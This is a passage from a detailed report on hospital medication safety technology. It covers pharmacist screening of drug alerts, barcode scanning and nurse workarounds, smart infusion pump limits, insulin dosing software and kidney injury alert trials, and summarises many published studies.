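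In Erlangen, pairs of pharmacists examined 647 of the 1,799 alerts. These were the alerts the software graded as severe and all the duplicate-drug warnings. The pharmacists found that 535 were correct about the drugs, but only 105 were relevant to the patient. For example, the software correctly warned that candesartan and spironolactone, two drugs for the heart and blood pressure, can together raise potassium. The pharmacists judged this alert irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

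| Hospital | Alerts checked | Recommendations to doctors | Accepted by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven | 39,481 | 3,205 (8%) | 56% of notes and 83% of calls, in samples |
| Geneva | 447 | 90 (20%) | 70% |
| Erlangen | 647 | 86 (13%) | 92%, including advice that no alert had prompted |
| Lille, critical alerts | 1,554 | 594 (38%) | 71% |
| Lille, other alerts | 2,058 | 476 (23%) | 58% |

These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the hospitals because each hospital chose its own rules, and the Lille figures leave out 952 alerts that did not meet the rule's conditions, often because data had arrived late. The studies counted changes in treatment and monitoring, and none compared injuries among patients with and without the screening.

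The Erlangen pharmacists made 86 recommendations prompted by the software's alerts and another 158 that they would have missed if they had only worked through the alert list. About half of the 158 concerned problems such as a patient needing a drug that nobody had prescribed.

### Whether doctors follow the advice

Screening helps only if the doctor accepts the resulting advice. In *Physicians’ acceptance of pharmacists’ interventions in daily hospital practice*, Zaal, den Haak and colleagues (2020) studied 841 recommendations that pharmacists at a Rotterdam hospital made by telephone in 2012 and 2013. Doctors accepted 599 of them, or 71.2%. The researchers could not tell what happened in 51 cases, and excluding those raises the acceptance rate to 76%.

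False alarms explain few of the refusals. Two specialists in clinical pharmacology, one of them a physician, judged only 19 of the 841 problems clinically irrelevant. Doctors were more likely to accept advice about patients on more than 20 drugs, perhaps because it is hard to keep track of so many. The odds that they accepted it were about half as high when the patient had been taking the drug before admission. The researchers suspect that hospital doctors hesitate to change a treatment that another doctor started and that seems to be working.

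Doctors can also be right to refuse a recommendation. In Geneva, they turned down 27 recommendations, and in 23 of these cases they thought the benefit of the treatment outweighed the risk. Skalafouris and colleagues acknowledge that a pharmacist on the telephone, who has not talked to the patient's team, sometimes finds that balance hard to judge.

How the advice arrives probably matters too. In Leuven, doctors accepted 83% of recommendations that came with a call and 56% of those that came only as a note, though pharmacists called only about the most serious problems. Some notes may have gone unread. The Leuven program also sent automatic notes, without a pharmacist screening them, that suggested switching from an intravenous drug to an oral one. Doctors made the switch after only a third of these notes. Robert and colleagues cite a comparison in which doctors accepted 84% of suggestions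 from pharmacists on the ward and 65% of those from the central pharmacy.

### The case against pharmacist screening

The Geneva team estimated that screening took pharmacists one to three hours a day, which comes to roughly two to six hours for each of the 63 changes. It spared doctors 357 irrelevant alerts, which at five seconds each would have taken them about half an hour over the whole study. Screening is therefore worth the time only if pharmacists prevent harm that doctors would have missed.

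Leuven spends much less pharmacist time on each alert. A half-time post covers the list, which has about 500 alerts a week, so the pharmacist has a little over two minutes for each, including notes and calls. That is enough time to see that a doctor has already lowered a dose, but hardly enough to study a complicated case.

Supporters of screening can reply that the alternative is often no pharmacist. Before PharmaCheck, Geneva's pharmacists reached about 45 patients a week on their ward visits, whereas the program searched about 200 records a day. Zaal and colleagues add that if a central pharmacy handles the alerts, pharmacists on the wards can look for problems that software finds poorly, such as side effects. This works only if the hospital has enough pharmacists for both jobs. If it moves pharmacists from the wards to handling alerts, it may lose the kind of advice that made up most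 of the Erlangen total.

The lack of pharmacist cover at night and on weekends is a more serious weakness. Lille's on-call pharmacist works from 8:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. on weekdays, or 50 of the week's 168 hours. An alert that fires just after the shift ends on Friday waits 62 hours. Lille defined critical alerts as those that need a rapid response, and the most common one concerned patients who had high potassium and were still receiving more of it. Laboratories often telephone dangerous results to the ward, which gives some protection, but some dangerous drug problems don't produce such a result.

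One remedy is to send critical alerts to the doctor on call when no pharmacist is available. Judging by the daytime figures, more than half would be irrelevant. But Lille's pharmacists handled only about 71 critical alerts a month across the hospital, so a night doctor would see a few per shift at most. Those interruptions would be reasonable, because without the alerts a patient could be left on potassium until Monday.

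Screening may also just move alert fatigue from doctors to pharmacists. According to *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a systematic review of alerts in pharmacy systems, pharmacists often override interaction warnings too, and researchers stopped one study early because of false alarms. Robert and colleagues warn that the many invalid alerts in Lille could tire the pharmacists who check them.

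Omoto, Inagaki and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospitals in Iwate Prefecture, Japan, for *Implementation of medication alert systems and pharmacist satisfaction*. Of the 41 that replied, 33 had alerts for pharmacists, and three of the other eight cited a lack of money. On a seven-point scale, pharmacists' median satisfaction with their alerts was 5, but it was 2.5 for allergy checks and 2 for checks against the patient's diagnoses. The most common complaints included too many alerts and warnings that conflicted with the pharmacist's judgment. The survey is only weak evidence of alert fatigue, because it did not measure fatigue and the two lowest scores came from about a dozen hospitals each.

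It found a clearer problem with what the alerts covered. Only 12 of the 33 pharmacist systems could check for allergies, and five of those 12 hospitals had switched the check off. Seven of the 33 had a manual that specified what the pharmacists' alerts covered. A doctor who dismisses an allergy warning because they expect the pharmacy to check again could easily be mistaken.

Pharmacists may cope better with false alarms than doctors. They can plan time to review a list of alerts, while doctors see the same warnings in the middle of ordering medication. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (2019) summarizes a systematic review by Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, who concluded that giving prescribers and pharmacists different alerts was the most successful way to reduce alert fatigue. In South Korea, where both professions see pop-up warnings, *Physician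 and pharmacist satisfaction and clinical needs* reports that pharmacists had twice the odds of being satisfied with the system.

Pharmacists who work with the list every day can also improve its rules. After Lille added drug doses to the data its rules could use, the share of valid alerts that led to a recommendation rose from 28.5% to 32.0%, and doctors' acceptance rose from 61.5% to 72.2%.

It is unclear how often pharmacists dismiss an alert that matters. In Leuven, 36,276 alerts went no further than the pharmacist, and the researchers did not report what happened to those patients. They gave the pharmacists ten test alerts and found good agreement (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect), but pharmacists who agree on ten test cases could still become careless after hundreds of alerts in a week.

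A hospital can also send different alerts to different clinicians. Skalafouris and colleagues suggest showing doctors the alerts that would often lead to a change even without pharmacist review, and sending the rest to pharmacists to sort first. In Geneva, 17 of 38 alerts about two anticoagulants led to a change, which makes this rule a good candidate for the doctor's ordering screen. Most of the false alarms occurred because the doctor had explained in free text that the patient should take the drugs at different times. The rule could not read this text, though a language model might. Pharmacists never called a doctor about the 33 alerts for two drugs that both raise serotonin, so that rule needs to be fixed before anyone receives its alerts.

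A third option is to alert both clinicians together. The trial protocol *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes alerts that encourage prescribers to work with specialist pharmacists in anticoagulation clinics when a patient has an unsafe prescription. The alerts would also cover changes in the patient's condition after the first prescription.

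### The nurse's duty to call

Suppose the alert about enoxaparin goes to the nurse who is about to give the evening dose. The nurse may withhold the dose but normally cannot order a smaller one. Withholding it can be unsafe because the patient may need the drug to prevent a clot, so the nurse has to find a doctor.

A nurse who receives the alert has to call the doctor but has no authority to decide what to do about the order. If the doctor is in surgery or does not call back, the nurse must choose between waiting, calling someone more senior and handing the problem to the next shift. Other patients may get their drugs late in the meantime. Dismissing the alert does not correct the order, so the next nurse can face the same warning.

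The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* points out that nurses routinely have to respond to alerts that did not arise during prescribing. It also describes decision support for the drugs nurses give as largely underdeveloped. None of the studies described here sent the same alerts to nurses in one group and doctors in another. The argument against having nurses pass alerts on to doctors therefore rests mainly on how hospitals divide authority.

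In discussing errors in electronic records, Xie and colleagues argue that the people accountable for an error should be those who can change its cause. By that principle, an alert about a wrong dose should go to someone who can order the right one, even if the nurse also needs to know that the dose is in doubt. Some hospitals apply similar logic when they send deterioration alerts straight to a rapid response team. A hospital can also give nurses more authority to change doses, as written protocols for adjusting heparin already do.

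Nurses are the right people to receive some alerts. At the Rotterdam hospital that Zaal and colleagues studied, pharmacy technicians review certain alerts first. If two drugs only need to be given further apart, the technician arranges this with the nurse. Calcium, for instance, interferes with the absorption of the thyroid drug levothyroxine, and giving them some hours apart solves the problem. Other interactions that probably need action go to a pharmacist.

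Nurses already receive many alerts. *A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden* reports that nurses at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta saw 532,265 interruptive alerts of all kinds in the first half of 2022 and acted on 7.9% of them. A nurse trained in information systems led an effort to fix the most frequent ones, with help from a doctor and a usability engineer. They shortened the wording, made alerts appear at more useful times and watched nurses try the new versions on the wards. The main redesign took the lead nurse about 50 hours.

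In the second half of the year, nurses saw 308,846 alerts, 42% fewer, and acted on 16.0%. The number they acted on also rose, from about 42,000 to about 49,000, so the team had not simply removed the useful alerts. The project did not track patient outcomes for every alert. The figures also do not separate medication alerts from the rest or show how many of the ignored alerts required an action that nurses had no power to take.

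Alerts can burden a few nurses heavily even when they add little to a hospital's total. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* found that pump alerts for continuous infusions added little to the overall load in a neonatal intensive care unit. But they clustered on certain babies and infusions, and one drug given to one baby could trigger the same alert repeatedly. The nurse caring for that baby may have to spot a real dosing error among many identical warnings.

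## Scanners, cabinets and pumps at the bedside

To give an intravenous drug, a nurse may use a cabinet that stores the drug, a scanner that matches it to the patient, and a pump that delivers it, all within a few minutes. These devices catch many errors at a stage where people in the 1993 Boston study caught almost none, but each one leaves some for the nurse to find.

| Device | What the nurse does | What it checks or works out | What it cannot detect |
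|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensing cabinet | Selects the patient and the drug, then takes the drug out | Whether a pharmacist has approved the order | A drug that someone stocked in the wrong place |
| Barcode scanner | Scans the wristband and the package | Whether the patient and drug match an order that is due | A wrong order, or a package with the wrong label |
| Smart pump | Picks the drug from a list and enters the dose | Whether the dose is within the hospital's limits | The wrong patient, the wrong bag, or a wrong dose within the limits |
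| Pump programmed from the record | Scans the patient, bag and pump, then confirms the settings | As above, and copies the dose from the order | A wrong order within the limits |
| Insulin dosing software | Supplies a glucose value and gives the dose that comes back | The dose itself | A false glucose value, or a meal the patient didn't eat |

### Taking a drug before the pharmacist has seen the order

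Hospitals keep a list of drugs that nurses can take from the cabinet "on override", without a pharmacist's approval, because an emergency may not allow time to wait for it. "Override" means something different here than it does for prescribing alerts. Grissinger (2015) points out in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* that the nurse is skipping a review that might have produced a warning, rather than dismissing one, and has to judge whether waiting would harm the patient.

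Grissinger analyzed medication errors that Pennsylvania hospitals reported to the state's patient safety agency in 2013 and 2014. Of 583 errors that involved overriding a technology, 449 (77%) concerned cabinets, 48 order entry and 44 barcode scanners. The most common cabinet error was taking a drug that nobody had ordered for the patient. In one case, a nurse misread a comment about warfarin in the medication record as an order for 2 milligrams. Pharmacy staff noticed the next day, when they reviewed the list of overrides.

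In another case, a doctor ordered two long-acting opioids for the same patient, and a pharmacist put the order on hold to ask about it. The patient was in pain, so the nurse took one of the drugs on override and gave it. The pharmacist later learned that the patient normally took the short-acting form.

More than three-quarters of the 583 errors reached the patient, but only two caused harm. These are reported errors, so they do not show how often overrides go wrong. Grissinger cites a separate review that gives a better idea of the rate. Of 470 cabinet overrides, 11.7% (about 55) did not match the written order. Such errors can be fatal, as in 2017, when a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center died after a nurse took out the wrong drug on override.

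Intensive care units and emergency departments, where nurses most often need a drug immediately, made up less than a quarter of the care areas in the Pennsylvania reports. This suggests that many of the overrides were not for emergencies. Some nurses override because the pharmacy is slow to approve orders, so a hospital that shortens its override list also needs to speed up approvals, or patients will wait longer for their drugs.

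### What a scan confirms

In barcode medication administration (BCMA), the nurse brings the patient's medication record to the bedside on a mobile computer. If a scan doesn't match the orders, a warning appears, which the nurse can usually override by giving a reason.

In the best-known study of this technology, from 2010, Eric Poon and colleagues observed about 14,000 doses at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, on units with and without scanning. Nurses made errors other than wrong timing in 11.5% of doses without scanning and 6.8% with it. Errors that could have injured a patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%.

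Later research broadly agrees. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* summarizes four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning reduces errors in drug, dose, patient and route but has little effect on errors in timing. Results varied considerably between hospitals, probably because staff used the systems differently. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* cites a reduction in administration errors of up to 54%, but a typical hospital should expect less. It also cites conflicting findings on time. In one study, medication rounds took longer with scanning, while in another, nurses spent the same time giving drugs and less on tasks such as acknowledging orders.

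Scanning a drug does not catch an error in the order. In a San Francisco hospital in 2013, a nurse scanned dozens of antibiotic tablets for one patient, and the scanner confirmed that they matched an order for a massive overdose. The software also relies on the label. In *It's Not Just a System Error* (Alshammari, 2026), one of the 14 Saudi nurses interviewed warned that a drug with the wrong pharmacy label can pass the scan unless the nurse is alert.

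Part-doses are another weak point. If the order is for 5 milligrams and the ward has only 10-milligram tablets, the nurse has to halve the tablet and correct the dose the software recorded.

Nurses sometimes override correct warnings. One Pennsylvania patient received the morning drugs early, including long-acting morphine, before dialysis. When the patient came back, a nurse gave the same drugs again despite warnings that it was too soon. Another nurse dismissed a warning that a warfarin tablet was for a different patient and gave it anyway. The dose was right only because both patients had the same order.

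### Workarounds as shortcuts and as repairs

Nurses can also avoid the check without overriding any warning. In 2008 Ross Koppel, who had earlier led the study of errors that order entry encouraged, and several colleagues published a study of scanning at five hospitals. They found that nurses had overridden alerts for 10.3% of the drugs they charted. They also described 15 kinds of workaround, such as fixing copies of patients' barcodes to carts and doorframes, and traced them to 31 causes.

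The same practices appear in more recent research. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies from six countries, and eight of the studies reported workarounds. Nurses scanned spare wristbands, scanned one package in place of several, and kept empty vials to scan later. Some took only the scanner into the patient's room and left the cart, where the warnings appeared, in the corridor.

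The causes were often mundane, such as wet or torn wristbands, dead batteries, sleeping patients, and some carts that could not enter isolation rooms. On the children's wards studied in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, printers for new wristbands often failed, colleagues borrowed the laptops that nurses needed for scanning, and liquid medicines smeared the barcodes on their bottles.

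Managers often see these practices as unsafe shortcuts, with good reason. A nurse who scans a spare wristband at the desk has confirmed that the drug is right for the name on the band, but not that the right patient is about to get it. The record looks the same as it would after a proper check, so a hospital could have a scanning rate near 100% and still have nurses giving drugs to the wrong patients.

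Nurses often see a workaround as a fix for a system that does not suit their work, a view that Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *I know I shouldn't but …*. They observed all or part of 91 shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals and interviewed 45 nurses. The fieldwork appears to date from the early 2010s, and it covers electronic medication records in general, not only scanning.

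Policy required nurses to take the computer to the bedside, but many left it outside the rooms of infectious patients so that it wouldn't carry bacteria to the next room. To check the drugs without it, some wrote the details on a cup or memorized them. Others had a colleague stand at the door and read the record aloud, particularly for controlled drugs.

The two hospitals' software also put different amounts of pressure on nurses. In one, a symbol for overdue drugs appeared beside the patient's name on the ward list, where colleagues could see it and work out which nurse was responsible. Nurses there described it as a sign of personal failure. The other hospital's software showed the warning only inside the patient's chart, and most nurses treated it as a useful reminder. Nurses prepared several patients' drugs at once to avoid late doses, or hid late doses by marking the drug as "delayed",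 which cleared the symbol.

Some nurses gave drugs early and signed for them at the scheduled time. Other software then uses the incorrect record. If a nurse gives a painkiller at 7:30 and records it at 9:00, the next dose will seem due an hour and a half later than it really is.

Many of the nurses disliked working this way. They believed that managers quietly expected them to break some rules but would not support them if a patient came to harm. One nurse said in an interview that they never used workarounds, although the researchers had watched them do so.

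Each view is right about some workarounds. When a colleague reads the record aloud at the door, someone still compares the drug with the order, but when a nurse scans a spare wristband, the patient's identity may go unchecked. Debono and colleagues cite similar findings from Tucker and colleagues, that workarounds dealing with a failure in the hospital's operations could lead to better results for patients, while those avoiding a required process were associated with worse results. None of this research measures how many patients a given workaround has harmed or protected.

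Debono and colleagues propose sorting rules into three groups: those that nurses may work around when it helps the patient, those that need a senior colleague's agreement, and those that nobody may break. This would at least let nurses report a problem without admitting misconduct. Ranking nurses by how often they scan is likely to discourage such reports. Kuitunen and colleagues list these comparisons among the barriers to proper scanning, because nurses cannot control whether a barcode is readable, and a nurse under pressure to reach a target can scan a spare wristband.

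### Dose limits in the pump

An ordinary infusion pump delivers fluid at whatever rate the nurse enters and has no information about the drug in the bag. With a smart pump, the nurse first selects the drug and its concentration from the pump's drug library. If the dose exceeds a soft limit, the pump displays a warning, but the nurse can continue. If the dose exceeds a hard limit, the pump will not run at that dose. The nurse must then lower the dose or leave the library and program the pump in basic mode, which has no drug limits.

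*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) describes the first full year of a smart-pump system at a hospital in Bogotá. Nurses used the pumps' drug library for only 66% of 35,738 infusions in 2023, so the other third had no dose check from the pump. Hard limits stopped 5,589 attempts to set a dose. The limit for norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and someone tried to enter 280. For the sedative midazolam, the limit was 15 milligrams an hour and the highest attempt was 200.

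Doses that far above the limit are almost certainly mistakes, and stopping them is a clear success. Other blocked doses were only slightly above it, such as 0.9 micrograms of norepinephrine, which a nurse might have entered on purpose for a patient whose blood pressure was collapsing. The total of 5,589 therefore can't be read as a count of prevented overdoses.

Hospitals that have used smart pumps for longer use the pumps' drug library for a larger share of infusions. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analyzed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. On average, nurses used the library for 95.9% of infusions, although the figure was only 73.2% in one dataset. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and their data run from 2014 to 2020.

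The pumps produced about 33 alerts for every 100 infusions that used the library. Most were a third type, which appears when a nurse changes the rate of a running infusion by more than a set percentage.

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Nurse continued unchanged | Changes of dose or rate that Souza and colleagues counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 289,650 |
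| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 80,647 |
| Large change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 55,601 |

Souza and colleagues call the changes in the last column "good catches" and report one for every 34.5 infusions. This somewhat overstates the evidence that the pumps are effective, because every hard-limit alert counts as a good catch, even if the nurse then used basic mode. The researchers also could not tell whether the original dose would have harmed anyone.

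When nurses could override an alert, they did so 96.4% of the time. Many of the overridden alerts were probably false alarms, since nurses in intensive care often have to change an infusion rate sharply to keep a patient's blood pressure steady. But the data do not include the drugs or the patients' conditions, so it is impossible to tell how many of the overrides were right.

High library use did not mean that a hospital had better alerts. Hospitals at or above the recommended 95% had 32.3 alerts per 100 infusions and the rest had 36.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Nurses in both groups overrode almost every alert, at nearly identical rates.

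The number of alerts depends heavily on how each hospital sets its dose limits. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, cite another analysis that found only one programming alert for every 48 infusions. Hospitals often choose wide limits to reduce alerts. Some patients need very high doses of heparin, insulin or opioids, but limits wide enough for them also let through doses that would be dangerous for everyone else. Mamdani and colleagues suggest that AI could set different limits for different groups of patients, which would allow tighter limits for most people, though they knew of no pump that yet used AI.

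Even with ideal limits, the nurse still has a good deal to check. The pump cannot detect that the infusion is connected to the wrong patient or that the patient's condition has changed. It also cannot check that the concentration the nurse selected matches the bag, so if the pharmacy has sent a bag twice as strong, the patient gets double the dose shown on the screen.

### When the record programs the pump

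Hospitals can reduce typing errors by connecting the pump to the electronic record. The nurse scans the patient, the bag and the pump, and the software copies the drug, dose and rate from the order to the pump. The nurse checks the settings and presses start, and the pump then sends data on the infusion back to the record. Mamdani and colleagues report that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals had this connection in 2021.

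The connection also means that nurses confirm a dose somebody else entered, which may make it harder for them to catch doctors' mistakes the way Boston's nurses did. Nurses have to look at a dose to enter it by hand, but they can confirm one already on the screen without thinking about it.

In another Pennsylvania case that Grissinger describes, a pharmacist entering a heparin order typed the patient's weight, 74 kilograms, into the dose field. The order became 74 units per kilogram per hour instead of 13. The pharmacist overrode a dose warning, for reasons that remain unclear. Another alert appeared when the nurse tried to program the pump automatically. The nurse then programmed it by hand, and the patient received 5,476 units in an hour instead of 962.

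The software gave two people a chance to stop this overdose. The nurse may have mistaken the second alert for a connection fault, in which case manual programming would have seemed a sensible way to start the heparin. An alert that showed the usual dose beside the ordered one would make that mistake less likely.

The evidence for automatic pump programming is promising but weak. Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, searched for studies up to July 2024 and found five eligible ones. These reported fewer errors of some kinds, more complete records, greater use of the drug library and fewer overrides of high-risk alerts. All five compared a hospital before and after the change, without a control group, and the reviewers judged them to be at serious risk of bias. Most measured how staff used the pumps rather than patient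 outcomes.

The review gives no pooled estimate of the benefit, partly because its main purpose was to test whether ChatGPT could help with reviewing. ChatGPT, using the now old GPT-4 model, agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 120 items. Agreement was lowest on items about what the studies had done and found, at 18 of 30.

Yun and van Zundert cite a 2025 review by Borrelli and colleagues in which connected pumps reduced administration errors by 15.4% to 54.8%. The wide range suggests the benefit depends on the hospital. Yun and van Zundert also warn that nurses may bypass the connection if it is slower than programming the pump by hand, and those infusions then lose the connection's protection against typing errors.

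### When software works out the dose

Insulin programs calculate the dose, whereas a person decides it with all the devices described so far. Insulin suits calculation because the right dose depends mostly on numbers, above all the patient's blood glucose, and someone has to recalculate it several times a day. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose, which doctors usually define as below 70 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL).

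For a patient on a continuous insulin infusion, the nurse measures and enters the glucose level, and the program calculates a new rate. The calculator at UC San Diego Health, which is part of the medication record, uses the current level, how fast it has changed since the last reading, and any change in nutrition. GlucoTab, an Austrian program for injected insulin, sets a starting dose from the patient's age, weight and kidney function. A doctor confirms the total once a day. After each glucose test, the program suggests a dose, which the nurse may change.

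Recent hospital trials have tested several of these systems. The glucose figures below come from sensors under the patients' skin, which take readings every few minutes.

| System | Patients | Who approved the doses | Glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL | Low glucose | Advice not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlucoTab, Graz | 30 on a diabetes ward | Doctor daily, nurse at each injection | 74.2% | 7.1% below 70 | Nurses: 0.5% of long-acting and about 15% of mealtime doses |
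| AI dosing program, Shanghai | 75 on diabetes wards | Doctor each morning | 76.4% | 3.3% between 54 and 70 | Doctors: 1.1% |
| Infusion calculator, San Diego | 35 in intensive care | Nurse at each glucose check | 82.8% | 0.5% below 70 | Not reported |

Only the Shanghai trial compared the software with doctors. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes to the software or to senior specialists with more than ten years' experience. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the software and 73.6% with the specialists. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that the software was not meaningfully worse. Low glucose was about equally common in both groups.

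This is a strong result because many hospital patients never see a diabetes specialist. But the trial lasted only five days per patient and excluded people with severe infections, serious kidney disease or surgery during their stay. Doctors on ordinary wards would most want help with those patients, because their insulin needs can change quickly.

Doctors in Shanghai adopted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations. The rate could be this high because the advice was nearly always right or because the doctors had stopped checking it. The good glucose control favors the first explanation, but it does not show whether the doctors would have noticed a bad recommendation, because the program may have made very few.

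The Austrian trial shows more clearly where nurses use their own judgment. Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart*, report that nurses almost never changed the long-acting dose but departed from about one in seven suggestions for mealtime insulin. When staff changed a dose, they usually lowered it, typically by 2 units. One plausible reason is that a nurse can see when a patient is too sick to eat the lunch the program has allowed for. The trial had no control group, and two of its authors worked for the company that makes GlucoTab.

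The trial also shows how much the measured rate of low glucose depends on the method. Of the fingerstick readings, 1.25% were below 70, compared with 7.1% of the sensor readings. An earlier hospital study that Aberer and colleagues cite found that the sensor reads low, but the sensor also records glucose in the hours between fingersticks. No patient needed another person's help for low glucose.

Programs for insulin infusions have a longer record in diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which the blood becomes acidic. Bhat, Zaman and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Glycemic Management Systems Versus Conventional Insulin Infusion Protocols in Diabetic Ketoacidosis*, combined seven studies with 3,874 patients. Patients whose nurses used software recovered no faster than those treated under conventional protocols, but their odds of a recorded episode of low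 glucose were about 80% lower for mild episodes and about 86% lower for severe ones.

The software prevents a great deal of harm if these differences are real, but none of the studies was randomized, and Bhat and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The groups may have differed in how sick the patients were and in how often nurses tested and recorded glucose. The studies also did not consistently report how often nurses did not follow the program's advice, so it is unclear how much of any benefit came from the software alone.

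Accurate glucose readings matter more when nurses rely on a calculator, because a false reading leads directly to a wrong dose. The San Diego hospital guarded against this when it let nurses use sensor readings in place of hourly blood tests. Giovannetti, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring–Guided Insulin Infusion in Critically Ill Patients* that a new sensor first had to agree with two blood tests, at least an hour apart, to within 20%. Nurses repeated the comparison every six hours. If the sensor showed less than 100 mg/dL, the nurse did a blood test at once and paused the insulin if the result was also below 100.

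These blood tests are independent of the sensor, so they can reveal an error that the calculator would otherwise turn into a wrong rate. Nurses had time for them because the sensor reduced their other work. A blood test took a nurse almost five minutes and reading the sensor took three seconds, so the researchers estimate that the sensor would save 50 minutes in a 12-hour shift. All 20 nurses who answered a survey preferred the new method. The study was small and had no comparison group for glucose control.

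Some systems now adjust doses without anyone approving each one. *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients* reports on 18 patients on ordinary wards who used the Omnipod 5, a pump that adjusts insulin by itself from sensor readings. Half of them spent at least 95% of the time in automatic mode. Among the 16 with enough data, glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 68% of the time and below 70 for only 0.17%.

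None of the 18 patients had a severe episode of low glucose, but with so few patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. Staff didn't decide any of the doses. They followed the glucose readings remotely and had to notice when the pump was going wrong and step in.

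## Watching the treated patient and calling a doctor

A patient can get the right dose of the right drug and still come to harm because the kidneys start to fail, breathing slows, or an infection spreads despite antibiotics. Hospital software now monitors vital signs and laboratory results for such changes and alerts staff when it finds them.

### How a result leads to a call

Suppose a patient takes ibuprofen for pain after an operation. Each morning the laboratory measures creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and one day the level has risen from 0.9 to 1.4 mg/dL. A rule in the electronic record compares the new value with the lowest one from the past week. The rise is more than 50%, which counts as acute kidney injury, so the software sends a message to a named person, such as the doctor on duty.

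That doctor has to work out whether ibuprofen is the cause and whether to stop it. If the doctor doesn't answer, hospital policies typically require the nurse to try a more senior doctor, and to call the rapid response team if the patient is getting worse quickly.

A deterioration score works in the same way but combines many measurements. Nurses can calculate the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) on paper by adding points for abnormal breathing, oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. The higher the total, the more urgently someone must see the patient. British hospitals must have an escalation policy based on a score of this kind, according to *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues, 2016).

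A nurse can also call a doctor because they think something is wrong. A patient on morphine might be harder to wake than an hour ago while every measurement is still normal. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* cites evidence that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before the vital signs change. But without a score to point to, the nurse must persuade the doctor to come. Nurses also write their concerns in comments beside the vital signs, where colleagues rarely read them.

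### Alerts about failing kidneys

Some drugs damage the kidneys, and many others build up to dangerous levels once the kidneys fail. Sonoda (2025), in *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs*, describes a program that looks for patients with declining kidney function who take a risky combination of an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a diuretic and one of two common types of blood pressure drug. Among 21,332 hospital patients, 290 were taking all three, and the program sent pharmacists alerts about 216 of them. The pharmacists proposed a change in 94 cases and doctors agreed to 73, but these figures don't show how many kidney injuries the changes prevented.

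Two large randomized trials in the Yale New Haven Health System measured what happened to patients. The earlier one, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals to usual care or to an alert that appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. Only people who could change orders saw the alert, so nurses without that authority and pharmacists did not. The alert offered a set of tests but did not identify which of the patient's drugs might be harming the kidneys.

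Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of the others had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. The alerts slightly increased the use of intravenous fluids and urine tests. A median of seven clinicians per patient opened the record and triggered the alert, so each could have assumed a colleague would deal with it, although the trial did not test this.

In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died (59 deaths), compared with 8.6% in usual care (33 deaths). Wilson and colleagues examined fluids, drugs, kidney consultations and the number of other alerts, but found that none explained the difference. They suggest that alerts might distract doctors from more important problems or lead them to give unnecessary treatment. Larger hospitals may also have other safeguards that catch the resulting mistakes.

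The difference could also be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare individual hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, which makes a striking difference easier to find. In the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group (7.9% against 9.0%), and across all six hospitals the death rates were identical. Still, the ethics boards had waived patients' consent on the assumption that an alert carries almost no risk, and the difference in the two non-teaching hospitals was large enough to undermine that assumption.

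The later trial tested a more specific message. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking at least one of three kinds of drug: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The alert encouraged doctors to stop these drugs.

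| Drug | Stopped within 24 hours, with alert | Stopped within 24 hours, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | 82% | 79% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 71% | 62% |
| Proton pump inhibitors | 22% | 17% |

Death, dialysis or worsening kidney injury occurred in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the usual-care group, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors were already stopping most of the painkillers, the drugs with the strongest case for stopping, so the alert could add little. It had more effect on how often they stopped the blood pressure drugs, but experts disagree about whether that helps the kidneys.

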